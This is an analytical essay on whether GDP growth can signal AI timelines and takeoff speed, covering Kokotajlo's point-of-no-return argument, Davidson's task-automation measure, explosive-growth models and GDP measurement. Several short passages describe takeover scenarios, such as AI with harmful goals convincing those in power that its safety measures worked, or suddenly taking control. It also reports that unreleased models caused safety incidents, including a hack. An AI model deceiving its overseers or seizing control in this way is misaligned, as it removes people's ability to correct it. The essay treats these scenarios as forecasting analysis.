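In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that world output is a poor guide to the changes that matter most. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also worked on the AI Impacts check, is mainly concerned with the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come when someone deploys a dangerous system, when its training finishes, or even years earlier.

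Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities, but each requires its own set of abilities and comes after its own delay. For growth, the delay is the time businesses take to put the abilities to use. The two would happen at about the same time only if both the abilities and the delays were similar, and Kokotajlo thinks anyone who expects this should have to argue for it. He compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperature.

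Several of his scenarios depend on cost or delay. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people can, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI adviser. Businesses need time to design products, test them and build factories. Conquest can be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés took Mexico in two years. Instead of conquering anyone, AI with harmful goals might only have to persuade the people in power that its safety measures had worked and that critics were paranoid. Many of those in power might already believe this.

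People could also pass a point of no return without any AI trying to take over. Governments might keep their best systems secret in a new cold war, or AI built for persuasion might damage public debate so badly that countries could no longer agree on how to control the technology.

Christiano's test gives the wrong signal in two of Kokotajlo's scenarios. In one, AI improves gradually, with many warnings and growing public alarm, but businesses take years to adopt it. Growth is still normal when a point of no return passes, and it then leaps from 3% to 300% a year. This counts as a fast takeoff despite the warnings. In the other, a government takes over the country's large computing centers and suddenly builds AI as capable as a person. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it hardly affects the economy, but it outwits everyone who might have stopped it. World output later doubles over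 four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow.

One objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so some extra growth should come before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, which he guesses is about 30%, before growth accelerated. By then, he suggests, it could probably also do enough to cause at least one point of no return. His argument depends on dangerous tasks being no harder to automate than ordinary ones. He says that his arguments are not conclusive and that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates.

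Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by what the world is like before the first point of no return, including whether smaller failures had given warning, how worried people were, how much the leading AI systems differed from one another, how many projects were near the front, and how strange events had become. GDP has the great advantage that it can be calculated from published accounts, while these features cannot, but Kokotajlo would rather measure the right thing vaguely than rely on a precise measure of something else. He also thinks the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better measure than world output. Share prices can move when investors expect profits, before the profits arrive.

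Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before a point of no return, partly because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. A company might deploy a new model throughout the economy in the months or years before a much better one was ready. If so, the delay before AI affects growth would be short, and the first of Kokotajlo's two scenarios would be less likely. Christiano's argument is stronger for software than for anything that requires new factories or official approval.

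### The dispute over growth before 1700

Kokotajlo also argued from history that non-Europeans had passed a point of no return by 1700, although world output still seemed to be on its old path. By then, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The Industrial Revolution conventionally began in 1760, and growth did not really take off until about 1850. Christiano had described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If so, Kokotajlo reasoned, something like the European conquests could happen before anyone saw faster growth.

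Christiano answered that European growth was already abnormal by 1700. He used population figures, since economists have better evidence for them than for output. The table gives average growth per year.

| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in about 500 years. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000. Standard estimates of the actual increase are closer to 50-fold.

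Kokotajlo pointed instead to estimates of world output, in which growth was 0.27% a year in the 1500s, 0.12% in the early 1600s and 0.40% in the late 1600s. But growth in the same estimates was 0.47% in the early 1300s, so an observer before 1700 could have dismissed the latest rise as another temporary swing. Christiano thought such an observer should look at a period long enough to include both the disasters of the Middle Ages and the recovery from them. Growth from 1000 to 1500 was still historically fast.

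Christiano put the case in modern terms by imagining American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven. In this scenario, cautious observers might not admit that a new era had begun until the end of the seven-year doubling, although life would have become very strange before then. Kokotajlo found this plausible and conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. He still thought a point of no return could plausibly come well before growth accelerated.

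Nobody in 1700 had figures for world output, and scholars still dispute the estimates. Governments now publish growth rates within weeks, so a modern acceleration should be easier to spot than the one before the Industrial Revolution. But the conquests took two centuries, and AI might leave much less time to act on the figures.

### Capable AI without fast growth

Laws can keep growth low even if AI is very capable. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers the possibility that governments will block AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. People could then have very powerful AI tools, and use them for work such as AI safety research, without becoming much richer. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his debate with Christiano. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining time went on getting permission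 to sell it, so designing one in an hour would hardly help.

Christiano replied that there was plenty left to improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and everything that goes into a data center. Some countries might refuse to build such things, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. World output could therefore accelerate even if most governments were restrictive, as long as a few large economies were not. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which rules prevent AI from having almost any economic effect until a system with harmful goals suddenly takes control, so growth figures would provide no warning.

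AI companies can also hold back their own models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

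A model that only its developer uses adds little to measured output. GDP includes investment in the computers that train it, and will include any improvements it makes to other products once customers buy them. But much of what such a model does has no price. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and the proof itself added nothing to GDP.

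Mills reported that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." These incidents support Kokotajlo's claim that AI can develop dangerous abilities before it affects the economy, although none of them was a point of no return.

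Companies could still sell the benefits of such models in limited forms, such as products for science or business. Growth might then rise somewhat, but it would reflect what companies chose to sell rather than their models' full capabilities.

### Measuring takeoff by the tasks AI can do

In a summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, Davidson considered timing the rise in economic growth from 5% to 30% a year. This would be easy to measure, but AI might become vastly more capable while bottlenecks kept growth low. His main measure is therefore the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

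A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a person's brain does. A plumber's work counts in part, because the plumber has to work out what is wrong and decide how to fix it. Davidson weights tasks by how much people earned from them in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay for doing that task / total pay for all tasks

If writing reports accounted for 2% of all pay, AI that could take over report writing would add two percentage points to the total. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task, so AI that can do half of all tasks has not automated half of them if the world's computers can run only one copy.

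Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion when he made the estimate, and about half went to workers, so automating 20% of their work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. He thought AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks at the time, based on estimates that the AI market was worth $10 billion to $100 billion.

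To forecast how long takeoff would last, Davidson divided a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was a 10,000-fold increase, though he considered anything from tenfold to 100 million-fold plausible. In a rough calculation, effective compute grew about threefold a year and takeoff lasted eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthened this to 12 years, and allowing AI to speed up its own development cut it to five. He then ran many simulations with different assumptions and used his judgment to adjust the results for what the model left out.

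| Chance that takeoff lasts no longer than this | Simulations (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

A three-year takeoff would be gradual in the sense that AI would pass through every stage. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying.

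Davidson's measure separates capability from adoption, so progress would still show up if regulation slowed adoption or a company withheld a model, as long as outsiders could test the model. But no statistical agency publishes the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. Researchers would have to list the tasks, test AI on them and judge which changes firms could make within a year. The economy also keeps creating new tasks, so weights from 2020 become less accurate over time.

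The share of tasks AI can do is also a poor guide to particular dangerous abilities. Davidson's model can't predict when AI will become exceptionally good at deception, even though it can estimate when AI could automate 30% of research and development. He thinks AI able to do every cognitive task could very likely disempower humanity permanently. A point of no return could therefore come before his measure reaches 100%, or even 20%.

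## Working out what growth very capable AI should produce

Anyone who judges AI by economic growth has to know how much growth a given level of AI should cause. If very capable AI would make output grow by 30% a year, then 3% growth is good evidence that no such AI is in wide use. But if it would add only one percentage point, the economy may grow by 3% even with such AI in wide use.

According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), economists and AI researchers expect AI to add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Some of the lowest forecasts come from extrapolating the time AI saves on today's tasks, while the highest come from models of an economy in which AI can replace workers.

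### Why some models predict growth of 30% a year

A common textbook formula for output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, L is labor, K is capital and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 23%, because each worker now has to handle twice as many machines. Doubling capital again adds another 23% and costs twice as much. Reinvestment alone therefore can't keep growth high. If the country could double its workers too, output would double.

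If AI can do a worker's job, firms can add labor by buying more computers and running more copies of the AI. Labor then accumulates through investment, as capital does, whereas no country can double its human workforce just by spending money. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments that this would lead to explosive growth, which it defines as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 30% in a single year.

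One of their models has no technological progress at all. The economy invests a fraction s of its output, partly in AI workers that cost c dollars each and partly in other capital. Steady growth is then proportional to s / c^0.7. With American figures for labor and capital, growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate c, Erdil and Besiroglu used a best guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and they priced the hardware needed to match it at about $15,000. At that price the economy has to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country. If the brain is ten times as fast, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost to a sixteenth in a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu left out the cost of robots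 and assumed that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

AI that can also do research creates a second feedback loop. More AI researchers improve technology, better technology raises output, and the economy can spend the extra output on still more AI researchers. New ideas get harder to find, which weakens the loop. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth keeps accelerating if

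λ/φ + β > 1

where a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves technology by λ/φ percent, and a 1% increase in all physical inputs, including AI workers, raises output by β percent. They take λ/φ to be about 0.32 for the American economy, so β has to exceed 0.68. If β is 1, doubling both the physical inputs and the research effort eventually raises output 2.5-fold.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticizes this kind of forecast for relying on models in which capital has no diminishing returns. The simplest versions do assume this, with β equal to 1, but the threshold of 0.68 allows for substantial diminishing returns. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a range of models and distinguishes the two loops. Fully automating production sharply raises the growth rate, while automating research as well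 makes growth accelerate.

The economist Robin Hanson reached similar growth rates without any research loop. In the model of Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, general technology and computers improve at fixed rates, and steady growth is

growth = (a + h × n + m × d) / (1 − k − m)

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology (1%), n is population growth (1.5%), and d is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35%, which halves them every two years). The weights of human labor, computers and other capital in production are h, m and k.

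Before machines can replace people, h is 0.25, m is 0.02 and k is 0.5, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year. Once they can, labor's weight shifts to computers, so h falls to zero and m rises to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Erdil and Besiroglu give the growth rate after this change as 40%. These rates are continuously compounded, so growth at 45% would raise output by 57% in one year.

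Growth jumps because falling computer prices now affect more than a quarter of production instead of a fiftieth. The result therefore depends on how fast prices fall. If they halved every four years, the formula would give growth of about 25%. Hanson also considered jobs that customers want only people to do. If these kept a fifth of labor's original weight, output would still double every 27 months.

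### How tasks that stay slow hold back output

In Hanson's model, as in the textbook formula, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, but in much real work it can't. Suppose a firm writes safety reports that each take one hour to draft and one hour to check. With 1,000 hours of work, the firm produces 500 reports.

AI then makes drafting a thousand times faster. Each report now takes 1.001 hours, so the firm produces 999 reports instead of 500. Even instant drafting would allow only 1,000. Checking, which used to take half of all working time, now takes 99.9% of it. Output nearly doubles only if the people who used to draft can check instead. If they can't, the firm still produces 500 reports.

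Economists describe how well plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for the safety reports, which need drafting and checking in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or more, unlimited output of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. Between these values, suppose AI does most tasks in unlimited amounts while a fraction f stays as slow as before. If all workers and equipment move to the slow tasks, a formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's review simplifies to

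new output / old output = (1 / f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that stay slow | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 7.2-fold | 16-fold | 102-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 72-fold | 400-fold | 22,000-fold |

These are level effects, so the growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A 7.2-fold rise adds about 22% a year if it takes ten years and 4% a year if it takes fifty. The largest figures are unrealistic because AI can't do unlimited work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million AI workers.

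Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. With σ = 0, reducing the slow share from 50% to 49% raises output by 2%, while reducing it from 2% to 1% doubles output. An economy could therefore automate tasks at a steady pace for decades with modest growth, then grow extremely fast at the end.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call slow tasks "weak links" and think they will restrain growth for a long time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they calculate that unlimited productivity in everything software now does would raise American GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

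These figures assume that the people and equipment AI replaces produce nothing elsewhere. If they were equally productive in the other two-thirds of the economy, output would rise by about 78% instead. So the effect of automating office work depends heavily on how well office workers can do other jobs, such as nursing or electrical work.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth in American private business since 1950 would have disappeared if firms had automated no more tasks after that year. Better machines for already automated tasks would have helped little, because the tasks still done by people would have limited output. If this pattern continues, they project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as the computer industry has, income in their model becomes infinite around 2060. This happens only if machines eventually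 take over every task.

The historical estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

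The value of σ is also in dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labor, but Jones and Tonetti point out that this is not the same as substitution between tasks. When firms automate a task, they replace labor with capital even if no other task can substitute for that task.

Computers are the best historical example for the weak-link argument. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet people are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that labor stayed scarce with earlier technologies but would not with AI that can replace workers. Their reply works only if AI can do nearly everything. Coey's *Why Economists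 and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

A bottleneck can prevent infinite growth and still allow very fast growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck will be human verification, and that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must oversee will hold back explosive growth. But even if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0) and 1% of them stay slow, output can still rise a hundredfold, which is about 17% a year over thirty years.

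### Bottlenecks in research

The same dispute arises over research, where the feedback could be strongest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research. Progress would accelerate if a quantity called r exceeded 1, meaning that research labor grew fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. Erdil and Besiroglu's comparable figure for the whole American economy, λ/φ, is only 0.32, so AI research could speed up long before research in general does.

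Christiano's point that AI research also needs computers and large experiments applies here. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names human labor and data as other possible bottlenecks.

Automation might overcome such bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys models on both sides of this question, including one in which growth explodes despite hard-to-automate tasks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. In that case, the share of work that remains slow shrinks before it can halt progress. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as how much work AI can do at a given time.

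### Land, laws and slow adoption

Erdil and Besiroglu judged each of nine objections to explosive growth unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. One objection is that the economy could run out of land or energy. They reply that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that buildings and cities cover only 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. If land use rose in proportion to output, output could grow by 30% a year for about 16 years before the land ran out. People would surely object to new building long before then, so the political limit is much tighter than the physical one.

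Factories and power plants take time to build. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, and explosive growth would require twice that peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could speed up construction enough to reach that rate. But an AI boom would need many new kinds of plants, whereas China could copy ones that other countries had already designed.

Regulation could slow growth by limiting large training runs, restricting the data that developers may use, or requiring people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the enormous profits from AI, and its military value, to undermine such rules. They compare the rules to Britain's bans on the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, which lasted from the 1780s to the 1840s but failed because of smuggling. The comparison is weak for hospitals, because Britain was trying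 to keep machines from foreigners, not from its own factories. A government can enforce rules on its own hospitals much more easily than it can stop smuggling.

Growth might also stay moderate because some tasks are far harder to automate than others. If automation raised output 10,000-fold evenly over 80 years, growth would be about 12% a year, well short of explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation could take more than 30 to 40 years, given how quickly computing and software improve.

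Unreliable AI would leave more tasks to people. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth might well not happen if a quarter of tasks stayed unautomated and σ were about one-third. Output would then rise about eightfold, which is an average of 23% a year if the rise took ten years and 11% if it took twenty.

Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. They warn against combining the objections as if they were independent, since a single fact, such as a low σ, would strengthen several at once. Their estimate is of little use for predicting growth from AI that can do only half of all work, which is closer to the situation people will face when they first have to interpret the growth figures.

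### What economists and AI experts forecast

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked several groups to forecast both AI progress and the American economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of exceptional accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

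Participants considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

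An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week suggests that AI's programming ability is already nearing the level in the moderate scenario.

The table shows each group's median forecast of average yearly GDP growth over two five-year periods. "AI experts" combines the industry and policy groups.

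| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, economists expect annual growth of only 3.5% two decades later, which would double output in 20 years rather than 28. AI experts expect 5.3%, slightly more than the 5% Nadella named for rich countries, which would double output in about 13 years. Every group's median forecast is far below 30%.

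The economists' reasons resemble the weak-link argument. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars to hold growth down. Those who forecast the fastest growth mostly expected AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs.

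The forecasts may be too cautious. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have anchored people's answers. Individual economists were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Growth forecasts can differ because forecasters expect different AI, or because they expect the economy to respond differently to the same AI. Cunningham (2025) compiled many published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and concluded that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues quote this conclusion, but their own results suggest the opposite.

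They combined the economists' forecasts into a single distribution and divided its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. For growth in 2025–2029, the shares were:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given the level of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given the level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9% |
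| Disagreement between economists about the level of AI | 0.3% |

Disagreement makes up only 16.4% of the total, and about 98% of that disagreement concerns how the economy would respond. The pattern is almost the same for growth in the late 2040s.

Economists still disagree a great deal about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expect rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point, so moving from 6.7% to 20% changes a growth forecast by 0.13 points. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario, by contrast, ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points. If they expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same disagreement about its probability would change their forecasts by nearly four points. The 0.3% therefore reflects how little these economists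 expect AI's abilities to affect growth.

The method also hides some disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of the two is likelier isn't counted as disagreement about capability. Economists may also have imagined different AI when reading the same description, especially since each scenario combined software with robotics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in software than in robots. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts.

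### Why weak growth would not show that AI is weak

If economists are roughly right about how AI progress affects growth, growth figures are weak evidence of AI's abilities. Their growth forecasts for 2025–2029 center on about 2.3% without rapid AI progress (standard deviation 1.36 points) and 3.4% with it (1.98 points). If both distributions are bell-shaped, growth of 2.5% is about 0.6 times as likely with rapid progress as without it. Someone who started with the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress should lower it only to about 9% after seeing 2.5% growth. Even 5% growth should raise it only to about 37%.

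Someone who accepts Erdil and Besiroglu's models would learn more from the same figures, but only about AI that can do nearly all work. For them, growth of 2.5% would be strong evidence that such AI was not in wide use. It would be much weaker evidence against the wide use of AI that can do 80% of tasks, because the remaining tasks could hold output back.

Weak links may limit harm less than they limit growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that producing something requires every link in a chain to work, while an attacker has to break only one. AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system even if it had barely raised GDP.

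Prices and spending can help distinguish weak AI from strong AI held back by bottlenecks. If AI is strong and widely used but σ is below 1, what it produces should become much cheaper, and a growing share of spending should go to the tasks that remain slow, just as checking came to take almost all of the firm's time. If AI is weak, or firms hardly use it, neither change should be large.

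## Choosing a measure of output and knowing what it misses

When AI makes a product cheaper, the lower price also changes how much that product counts in the growth figures. To calculate one growth rate for an economy that produces apples, haircuts and software, statisticians have to value them all in money. If some prices fall much faster than others, the growth rate depends heavily on which year's prices they use.

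### Turning many goods into one growth rate

BEA's *Estimating Methods*, a chapter of the agency's handbook, illustrates this with an economy that sells only fruit.

| | Apples | Price of an apple | Oranges | Price of an orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | $0.20 | 30 | $0.10 |
| Year 2 | 20 | $0.25 | 20 | $0.20 |

Output rises 20% at year 1 prices, from $5.00 to $6.00, but only 5.9% at year 2 prices, from $8.50 to $9.00. Both growth rates are valid. They differ because an apple is worth two oranges in year 1 but only one and a quarter in year 2, so the extra apples count for less at year 2 prices.

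Since 1996, BEA has combined the two with a formula named after the economist Irving Fisher:

output in year 2 / output in year 1 = √[(Σp₁q₂ / Σp₁q₁) × (Σp₂q₂ / Σp₂q₁)]

In this formula, p is a price, q is a quantity, the small numbers are years, and Σ means adding up over all goods. For the fruit, the formula gives √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, or growth of 12.7%. BEA repeats the calculation for each pair of neighboring years and multiplies the results together, which economists call chaining. Figures in "chained 2017 dollars" are this index scaled to match actual spending in 2017. Choosing a different year would not change the growth rates.

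Before 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. This tended to overstate growth after the base year, because people buy more of whatever has become cheap and the old prices overvalue it. It also meant that growth rates for past years changed about every five years, when BEA moved the base year forward.

Statisticians can rarely measure output by counting units, so they usually divide spending by a price index. If people spend $14 on something whose price index has risen from 100 to 112, its real output is $12.50 at the original prices. Any error in the price index becomes an error in measured real output.

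### Why cheap goods lose weight

Suppose we measure output by how many copies of a fixed basket of goods a country can afford. The basket costs $100, half of it for goods AI can make. If AI makes those goods 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the same money buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes them 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same money buys about 2.0 times as many. An AI that is a thousand times better at cutting costs therefore raises measured output only slightly more, because almost all of the remaining cost comes from the goods AI can't make.

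Real GDP is not a fixed basket, because a chained index follows what people actually buy. For small changes, its growth is roughly

growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

where s is a good's share of spending and g is the growth in its quantity. A good that gets cheaper counts for less each year if people don't buy enough extra to keep up their spending on it.

Suppose a product starts with 10% of all spending. Every year its price falls by 60% and people buy twice as much, so spending on it falls by 20%. The quantity of everything else grows by 2% a year at constant prices. BEA's formula then gives these growth rates:

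| Year | Product's share of spending at the start of the year | Growth in its quantity | Growth in real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 100% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 100% | 2.1% |

After 20 years, the economy makes about a million times as much of the product as at the start, and GDP growth has almost returned to 2%. If people instead tripled their purchases of the product every year, spending on it would rise by 20% a year, and its weight in GDP growth would keep rising.

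### Whether growth figures can hide a revolution

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that steady GDP growth can hide enormous technological change. American real GDP had grown about sixfold since 1960, which seemed far too little to him given that he had a laptop, a smartphone with maps of most of the world, and an internet connection on his desk. He guessed that matching any one of these in 1960 would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income, if it was possible at all.

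Wentworth's explanation is that economists calculate long-run growth at recent prices. In his example, an economy makes three units each of apples and brass, all at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents a unit, and people buy 15 units of it and still buy three of apples. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Transistors are a much more extreme case, with a price that he estimates has fallen about a trillionfold since 1960. At recent prices, the transistors of 1960 were worth almost nothing, and measured growth since then mostly reflects things that are still expensive, such as real estate.

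He concluded that smooth GDP growth in the past is almost no evidence of whether AI will progress smoothly. Even after a huge jump in AI, some things, perhaps old master paintings, would stay expensive, and they would dominate growth measured at the new prices.

Wentworth's argument works better for long periods than for single years. A later review of his post pointed out that nearly all OECD countries now chain their figures. BEA's formula gives growth of about 102% in the brass example, so the breakthrough would be obvious in the year it happened. Wentworth knew that BEA chains its figures but thought the long-run result was similar, because rapid growth in one sector raises GDP growth for only a few years before the sector's weight in GDP shrinks. But someone watching for an AI takeoff would be looking for those few years of faster growth.

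GDP is more likely to miss a breakthrough that is cheap from the start. In a reply to Wentworth, the commenter maximkazhenkov imagined a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and slowly gets cheaper, people spend a lot on it and GDP rises. If it is almost free from the start, it adds little to GDP and puts much of the health care industry out of business, so measured GDP might fall.

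Another commenter defended the way real GDP treats cheap goods, using the example of wine made in 2058. No one can buy it today at any price, and it will be ordinary in 2058, but this infinite fall in price will hardly improve anyone's life. Prices show roughly how much people value one more unit of a good, so they are the right weights for small changes. Wentworth agreed, but said he was more interested in predicting the course of AI than in measuring welfare.

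For that purpose he preferred 1960 prices, because he thought they would show how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, rejects using old prices even to measure how much the economy has changed. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, the juice would be worth more than ten million times gross world product at last year's price of $2 a liter. Trammell argues that this would be a strange world with free orange juice, but that the economy would not have grown in any meaningful sense.

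### How new goods can slow measured growth

Trammell and Korinek found that, in a range of economic models, fully automating production would sharply raise growth. Trammell now argues that automation could instead slow GDP growth in a way that most models of long-run growth leave out. These models assume that people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. But as people get richer, they get nearly enough of one good and start spending on another, whose output may grow more slowly.

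In one example, an economy makes only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and after an initial burst the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend more of their money on music. When they spend equally on both, GDP grows by 3%, and growth eventually falls toward 1%. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music too, so they are better off even though GDP grows more slowly.

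If the quartets later disappeared, people would have as much food as in a world that never had quartets, but measured GDP would be lower. The same goods can therefore correspond to different levels of real GDP, depending on what people bought earlier.

Full automation could have a similar effect. Suppose robots double the output of every existing good each year, but those goods make up only 2% of spending. The other 98% goes to new kinds of goods, whose output grows by 1% a year. BEA's formula then gives GDP growth of about 2.5%. Measured growth would be this low even if machines did all the work and slow tasks no longer held back production.

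Trammell gives two reasons why inventing more goods might slow measured growth. Researchers would have to spread their efforts over more products, and makers of new products start with small quantities, so they may be slower to learn how to cut costs. He suspects that this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has stayed nearly constant for so long. But some new goods, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster than old ones, and his examples don't show which kind AI would produce.

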